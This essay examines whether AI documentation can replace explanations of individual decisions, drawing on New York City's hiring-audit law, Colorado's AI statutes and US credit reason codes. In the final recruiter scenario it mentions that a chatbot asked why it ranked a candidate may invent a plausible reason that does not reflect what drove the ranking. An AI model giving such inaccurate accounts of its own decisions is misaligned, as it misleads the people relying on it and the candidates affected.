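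The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. The 2025 index rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, so the drop doesn't mean that companies disclosed a third less. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used in training in 2024 but not in 2025. There is no comparable record for explainability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers lack the standardised data to track it over time.

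Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) explain in *Global AI Governance Overview* that, under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers may publish the rest of their documentation in part or not at all. Companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher in the transparency index, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models rather than about training data. The index came out only four months after the requirement took effect, so it is a poor test of the summaries.

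A summary of a model's training data may help a publisher find out whether a company trained the model on the publisher's articles. It would be of little help to a job applicant whose CV the same model assessed, because she couldn't work out how the model assessed her career from knowing which websites the developer used.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of whether documentation can replace individual explanations. It requires employers to publish information about their hiring software, but not to tell candidates why the software rejected them. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell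 candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

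*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

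Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although the employer might be breaking other laws.

Impact ratios can reveal a gap that accuracy figures don't show. The hypothetical lender whose scorecard was equally accurate for two groups approved 840 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 550 of 1,000 in group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.65. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the gap is due to mistakes. If the lender had approved exactly the applicants who would repay, it would have approved 800 in group A and 700 in group B, for a ratio of 0.88.

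### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what they found and asked the employers about anything they had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

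The researchers explain why nobody can know whether most of the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether this applies. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would owe candidates an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

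An employer without a published audit may be obeying the law, ignoring it or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can't conclude anything from a missing document. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a clear motive to keep bad results private, since a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost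 far more than a fine under the city's law.

### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. The later sample is also larger.

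The bigger problem is that the ratios may not describe what happened to real candidates. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to be similar for men and women whatever the hiring tool does, so an audit based on them doesn't measure how the tool treats either group.

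Employers may also post results pooled from several companies that use the same product. These results may include few or none of an employer's own candidates. Each employer can also set its own pass mark, which affects how many people from each group advance. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x further applicants could belong to it, then

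s / (n + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.21.

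On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure is still 28 per cent.

The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Leaving out small groups avoids misleading figures based on a handful of people, but the smallest groups then learn nothing about how the tool treats them.

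Despite these gaps, some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. A candidate rejected in the first year could then no longer find the results that applied to her unless somebody had saved a copy.

### What the city's inspectors noticed

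The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which is awkward because candidates can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

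The department had also checked 32 of the bias audits posted by employers and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. According to the review, department officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

This is one of the few cases that directly show how well a regulator finds faults by reading documents. Both teams had the same material, so their results must have differed because of how they read it. The Comptroller's result suggests that a better prepared department could have done much more with the same documents. However, the 17 items were possible breaches of the audit rules, not proof that any tool discriminated. The department has accepted most of the recommendations and plans to interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, so it will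 no longer rely only on what employers publish.

### What a rejected candidate could learn

Suppose a woman applies for a job, and a tool that scores CVs rejects her. The employer has followed the law. Its notice says that the tool assesses work experience and skills, and its audit found an impact ratio of 0.93 for women. From these documents, she learns that software took part in the decision and that women advance almost as often as men.

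A ratio of 0.6 would have given her a reason to consult a lawyer or apply elsewhere, and an explanation of her own rejection wouldn't have included that figure. But if the tool had misread the dates on her CV and credited her with one year of experience instead of six, she couldn't have learned that from either document. The audit's figures would still be correct, because she was one of the women who didn't advance.

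Real candidates are likely to learn less than she does. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Many employers had used their software supplier's audit report, so there were only 13 different reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Auditors don't have to say that a lower ratio is worse. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used. *New Research*, published by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

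Even candidates who understand an impact ratio have nothing to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish the same figure for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

The notice might have helped Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after a personality test. If it had told him, for example, that the software assessed emotional stability, he might have understood the problem without a friend's tip. The audit would not have helped him, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability.

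The law may do more good through its effect on employers. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and consider whether they need the tools. Candidates can benefit from that without reading anything, but they don't learn why they were rejected.

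### Registers of government algorithms

The UK and the Netherlands have national registers of the algorithms their governments use, and New York City publishes an annual report on its agencies' algorithmic tools. People can at least learn from a register that a system exists. The Dutch government didn't have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so an entry in a public register would have been an improvement, but people couldn't have learned from it whether the system had flagged them.

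Registers are only as complete as the reports that public bodies send in. City & State (2026), covering another review by the State Comptroller, notes that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In response, a city spokesperson said the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. The number could have risen because agencies reported more fully or because they bought more AI, and readers can't tell which without an independent count. British and Dutch public bodies also write their own entries, so even a long register there may be incomplete.

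### Whether experts and language models agree

Marino and colleagues tested how consistently people judge technical documentation under the AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, including credit scoring and recruitment systems. Each excerpt dealt with one requirement, such as risk management or human oversight. The researchers meant a third of the excerpts to comply with the Act and the rest to breach it in some way. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

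The raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed most about the risk management of a credit scoring system, which one rater scored 1 and the other two who assessed it scored 5. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six raters, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Without them, the agreement score rises to 0.786. Agreement may also improve once courts have interpreted the Act and technical standards are available. Until then, whether a developer's file passes may depend partly on which official reads it.

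The researchers also gave the excerpts to ten language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all but seven of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts' median. Some models were too generous, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which rated 54 per cent of the excerpts higher than the experts' median. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. An authority with few staff could use such a model to screen every file and send the doubtful ones to an official, which would address part of the problem in New York.

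However, this experiment tests only whether a model agrees with experts about a text. The excerpts can't be checked against real systems because the systems don't exist, and the researchers made the breaches visible in the text. A real developer may leave a fault out of the file or not know about it. For example, a file that mentioned Rotterdam's script for checking bias would have impressed a human or machine reader, even though the script went unused. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could word their documentation to get a good rating from a language model.

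### Missing, vague and irrelevant documentation

Documentation can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy: nobody publishes it, its content is too vague or unreliable to use, or it is accurate but doesn't help the person affected.

Someone who favours documentation could reply that New York wrote a weak law and enforced it badly. If so, better enforcement would deal with missing documents, and standard formats would deal with vague ones. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks candidates, however much weight the employer claims to give it, so that employers could no longer exempt themselves by describing their procedures differently. Gerchick and colleagues propose making employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Each audit would follow a standard, machine-readable format, identify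 the version of the tool, and stay online after the next one appeared.

Standard formats seem to work when software fills them in. On Hugging Face, tools for building models had automatically written 85 per cent of the sections on environmental impact. But these tools were recording carbon emissions, which a program can estimate more easily than it can explain why a developer thought it fair to count missed payments so heavily.

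The AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It treats credit scorecards as high-risk no matter how much weight the loan officer gives the score, prescribes in Annex IV what the file must contain, and lets the authorities demand the file and test the system. Annex IV files are therefore likely to be more complete than model cards or New York's bias audits.

Students, researchers and the Comptroller's staff could find the faults in New York's system because employers had to publish their audits. If the audits had gone only to the department, the public might have heard that officials had checked 32 of them and found a single problem. Annex IV files are confidential, so outsiders won't be able to check them, and the public will depend more heavily on how well officials read the files.

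Neither enforcement nor a better format would help the candidate whose CV the tool misread. If the employer's audit had used complete data on its own applicants and a competent inspector had checked every figure, the impact ratio of 0.93 would be reliable, but the tool would still have credited her with one year of experience.

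## How explanations depend on the developer's information

If a job candidate asks why a hiring tool rejected her, the employer may not know, because it bought the tool from another company and has only the result. It may need the developer's documentation to explain the decision, even where that documentation can't replace the explanation.

US lending illustrates how technical documentation and explanations of individual decisions fit together. Lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, and bank supervisors have expected them to document their models for well over a decade.

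### Documenting a bank's models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covers model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The regulators wanted banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and what its limits are. People who had not built the model would then test it and challenge its assumptions.

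The guidance also covered models that a bank buys. The bank was supposed to get evidence from the seller about the model's design and intended use, its test results, and its limitations. The regulators accepted that sellers often keep their code secret. When a seller did, the bank would have to rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs and seeing how the results changed.

The guidance was meant to protect banks from their own models, so the refused loan applicant would never see these documents. But a bank that followed the guidance when it bought its scorecard would have much of what it needs to explain her refusal.

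### How a lender chooses its reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

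The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, and these must describe factors it actually considered or scored. It can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the pass mark or that it followed its internal policy. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

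A scorecard takes away points under several headings at once, so the lender needs a way to decide which of them were the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. In the first, the lender compares the applicant's points under each heading with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 610 points in total:

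| Heading | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 160 | 150 | +10 |
| Time at current address | 90 | 110 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 130 | 235 | −105 |
| Share of available credit in use | 110 | 115 | −5 |
| Total | 490 | 610 | −120 |

Missed payments are the main reason, and her time at the address is a distant second. The bank could reasonably leave out her use of credit, since five points hardly make it a principal reason. Her income isn't a reason, even though she scored 40 points below the maximum for it.

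In the second method, the lender compares her with all applicants, including those it refused. Suppose they average 140 points for income, 105 for address, 200 for missed payments and 90 for credit use. She is now 70 points below average for missed payments and 15 below for address, and her credit use counts in her favour. These differences are her SHAP values, so lenders were using a simple form of feature attribution decades before SHAP existed.

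With either method, the bank needs her points under each heading and the averages to compare them with. According to the commentary, a lender can calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. But if the software company sells the scorecard as a sealed program that returns only the number 490, the bank has no points to average and can't say why she failed.

Companies that sell credit scores commonly deal with this by sending a few reason codes with each score. Each code is a number that stands for a phrase such as "missed payments on other accounts", which the lender looks up in the developer's documentation. The developer in effect chooses the reasons, and the lender passes them on. This works well as long as the lender has the right list. If the developer renumbers the codes in a new version and the lender keeps using the old list, the lender might give an applicant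 the wrong reason, such as that she moved house too recently.

In the notice, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, and it doesn't have to tell her that she would have scored 610 with a clean record.

She also can't tell from the words "missed payments" that the payments were a stranger's. But if the bank relied on a credit report, a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. She can then find the false entry without knowing anything about the scorecard.

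### When the model is too complex

A neural network doesn't assign points under each heading that a lender could compare with an average. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular saying that lenders could not use such a model if they couldn't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. That the model was too complicated or opaque to understand was no excuse. The bureau also warned that lenders who use a separate program to estimate the reasons afterwards must be able to check those estimates, which might be impossible for some models.

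A second circular, in September 2023, covered a form in Regulation B that lists common reasons for refusing credit. Lenders had been tempted to tick whichever box came closest. The bureau said a lender must write its own reason if none of the listed ones is accurate. If a model marks someone down because of her profession, for example, the lender can't tell her that her income was insufficient. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

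The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal didn't change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue a lender that breaks the rules. Neither the Act nor the regulation has an exception for complex models. But a lender that wants to defend a doubtful estimate no longer has to argue against the bureau's published view.

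The federal duty to give reasons falls on the lender, not the company that built its model, so a bank has to obtain the information it needs by contract. A large bank can refuse to buy a scorecard that comes without reason codes, but a small credit union may have to take what the developer offers.

### What Colorado kept

Colorado has tried to deal with this by giving developers a duty of their own. Its first attempt, Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024 and covered high-risk AI systems in fields such as lending, employment and housing. The legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

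Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new law as decidedly narrower. The main differences are these:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers' risk management programmes and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | Required | Dropped |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, in a different form |
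| Notice to the person after an adverse outcome | Required | Kept |
| Principal reasons for the outcome | Required by the law itself | Only in the proposed rules |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

An impact assessment is a deployer's written study of how a system might affect people, including whether it discriminates. To lighten the burden on business, legislators dropped these assessments of whole systems and kept the notice to each person. Someone who believed that documentation could replace individual explanations would have done the reverse. But the choice was a political compromise and doesn't show that the assessments were useless, since they were the part of the law most likely to reveal a difference between groups.

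The documentation that survived has a narrower purpose. Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, which uses are harmful, what categories of data they trained it on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and have a human review its results. Section 6-1-1702(1)(e) adds any information "reasonably necessary for the deployer to comply" with its duties to notify people. If the software company withholds the points for each heading, a Colorado deployer that needs them for its notices now has a legal claim to them, or at least to a workable alternative. The EU AI Act's instructions for use have a similar function, but the Act doesn't tie their content to what the affected person must be told.

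Developers must also notify deployers of updates likely to affect the results, and both must keep records for at least three years. The records may include the system's version, so a bank should be able to find out which list of reason codes applied on the day it refused someone.

### Where the new duty leaks

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also tell the person how to obtain more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used. The person can ask how to correct wrong data and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

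The deployer must provide the further information only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied it. If a developer breaks its duty and never tells the bank where some of the data came from, the bank can lawfully leave those sources out, and the applicant does not get the information she would need to trace a mistake. The deployer must still describe the system's role in the decision, regardless of what the developer has supplied.

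Human review also depends on the developer's information. Under the law, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output. A loan officer who sees only the score of 490 doesn't have that information. She could form her own view from the applicant's file, but she couldn't judge whether the score deserved any weight.

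Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must normally give companies 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, which assumes two-fifths of one full-time post. A developer that gives its customers too little information is therefore more likely to face a complaint from a deployer than action by the state.

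### Principal reasons return in the rules

The 2026 law doesn't mention reasons for a decision. A bank might comply with the law's wording by writing that it refused the loan and that an automated score played a part. The legislature left the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027.

The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, appeared on 11 August 2026. It would require deployers to describe "the principal reason(s)" specifically and accurately. As under Regulation B, citing internal standards would not be enough. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. A deployer that relied on a score would also have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it, and one that relied on an inference would have to identify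 the inference. For instance, an employer that inferred an applicant's social background from her job history and address would have to tell her.

The draft also applies the bureau's withdrawn position on complex models well beyond lending. Under the draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why a system influenced an adverse outcome. An employer whose supplier can't produce reasons would have to get them another way or stop using the tool for such decisions.

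The draft requires less of developers, who "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for working out which factors mattered most in a specific result. They could withhold trade secrets, but would then have to meet the duty with information that doesn't reveal them. For the scorecard, the company could keep the points table secret and send reason codes to the bank.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written by lawyers for employers, warns that the rules go well beyond the statute. Deployers can argue this because the 2024 law expressly required principal reasons and the legislature removed those words when it rewrote the law. But the legislature also told the attorney general to make sure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information" about these decisions, and a notice without a reason seems unlikely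 to provide that.

Some of the examples in the draft are also weak. In one, a rejected employee would learn that the principal reasons were her performance scores for the past six years and her result in a technical test. She would know which records to ask for, but not how far she had fallen short or whether one bad year had decided the outcome. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the department, explains well why specific reasons matter. An applicant has nothing to investigate if the employer only names "employment information", but if it writes that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it.

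The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The revision renumbered many of the rules, so the August wording on reasons may have changed or may still change. The final rules do not appear to have come out by early December, although they are meant to apply from 1 January.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Deployers would have to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker or court, and the October draft presumes that they know where their suppliers got the data. The Chamber calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and would let them name only categories, such as public records. Given only the category "credit reporting agencies", the applicant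 with a stranger's debts in her file would not know which agency had mixed up the files.

The Chamber also objects to giving people their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to reconstruct a model. It wants at least a year to comply after the final rules come out. The department has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

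### The lawsuit

A federal lawsuit could delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law as unconstitutional. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI's claims included that the law was too vague and burdened trade between states. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, arguing that the law "compels discrimination" and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

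Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. It told xAI to apply for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, whether under the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the court also barred the state from investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after its ruling on the injunction. That ban refers to the 2024 law, and it is less clear whether it protects companies that break the new one.

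The new law gives its opponents less to attack because it drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, which was the most obvious target for the equal protection argument. A duty to give truthful reasons is much closer to what lenders have done under federal law for decades. The Colorado General Assembly's text builds on that practice by letting a lender skip a second notice if its federal one also contains what Colorado requires.

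### A recruiter and a chatbot

All of these rules work best when a developer sells a system for a known purpose. But many employers now have access to a general-purpose language model whose developer does not know what they use it for.

Suppose a recruiter at a haulage company in Denver has 60 applications for a warehouse supervisor job. He pastes the CVs into a chatbot, asks it to rank them by how well each person fits the job, and interviews the top ten. A woman who has supervised warehouse staff for six years comes 34th. The recruiter glances at her CV, sees nothing to change his mind and rejects her, and she asks him why.

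| Who | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's developer | The model, its general test results and a usage policy | Any test of how well it ranks supervisors, and any knowledge that someone is using it to do so |
| The recruiter | The CVs, his request and the ranking | What the model took "fit" to mean, what it read in her CV, how often it makes mistakes, and perhaps which version he used |
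| The candidate | The facts of her career | The request, the ranking and everything that happened in between |

Colorado's duty to supply information doesn't apply to this developer, because it covers only developers that marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system to influence decisions of this kind. A chatbot may even fall outside the law's definition of decision-making technology if its usage policy forbids such decisions and nobody intends to use it for one. The recruiter did intend to, so he probably can't rely on that exception himself. As a deployer, he must give the candidate a notice, but nobody is required to give him the information he needs to write it. The EU's AI Act similarly excuses an original developer that has clearly ruled out such uses.

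The recruiter might reply that he made the decision himself. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and reached the same result. The recruiter could rebut this presumption by showing that he had independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant, but a glance at her CV would hardly count. He might have avoided California's rules more easily, which also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that those rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds.

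So the recruiter has to find a reason. He can't use the method in Regulation B, because the model gave no points and he has no average to compare them with. A scorecard's developer would have recorded which factors count and how much, but here nobody chose the factors. The recruiter left the meaning of "fit" to the model, so there is no written rule to consult.

The easiest option would be to ask the chatbot, which might answer that she has little experience managing people. If he asks in a new conversation, the model normally has no record of how it ranked her and can only produce a plausible reason from her CV. Tests by Mayne and colleagues suggest that even in the same conversation, the answer might not reflect what affected the ranking.

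He can learn more by experimenting. He runs the same request ten times, and she ranks between 25th and 43rd. Then he notices that her CV lists her employment dates in a separate column. He moves them next to each job, runs the request ten more times, and she ranks between 4th and 12th. The model had apparently failed to connect her dates with her jobs. He can now give her a reason that is probably true, and he should interview her.

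He did this without any documents from the developer, because he could run the system on changed data whenever he liked. Access to a model can therefore sometimes replace documentation for explaining a single decision. But he had to guess what to change, and he was lucky. If the developer had documented that the model often misreads two-column CVs, he would have known where to look and might have reformatted all 60 before he started. His test also works only while the same version of the system is available.

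### Filling in the missing information

The recruiter might do better to buy a product made for hiring. Suppose a software company builds one on the same language model and markets it for choosing candidates. The company then clearly owes employers the information they need for their notices. Under the August draft, it would also have to obtain the documentation for any decision-making technology it builds on, as far as possible, and pass it on. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which explains the draft's purpose, describes this as making information flow between the parties.

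But there may be no information to pass on. The law doesn't count a company as a developer if others built its component into a decision-making system without its actual knowledge. In its *Colorado ADMT Comments*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the department to further limit the responsibility of developers that supply general-purpose tools. The request is reasonable up to a point, because the developer of a language model can't test it for every job that employers might use it to fill.

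The software company knows that employers will use its product to rank CVs, so it can test how the product handles unusual layouts, career breaks and foreign qualifications, and document the results. To give an applicant a reason for a decision, an employer needs to know what the product extracted from the applicant's CV, which requirements it applied, and how reliably it does both. The employer doesn't need to know how the language model works inside, which these tests wouldn't reveal. The software company can therefore produce most of the necessary information, even if the language model's developer never wrote any.

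A recruiter who can't afford such a product can still make his decisions easier to explain by writing down the requirements himself, such as three years of supervising staff and a forklift licence, and asking the chatbot only to find those facts in each CV. He would then compare the facts with the requirements himself, so the chatbot, which is the uncertain part of the system, would produce only statements that the candidate can check. For example, if the chatbot found only one year of supervising staff, he could tell the candidate, and she could send him proof that she had done it for six.

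Colorado's law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human to review. If the chatbot reported her six years of experience as one and the recruiter rejected her for inexperience, he might not have to send her a notice. She would then learn about the mistake only if he chose to give her the reason.
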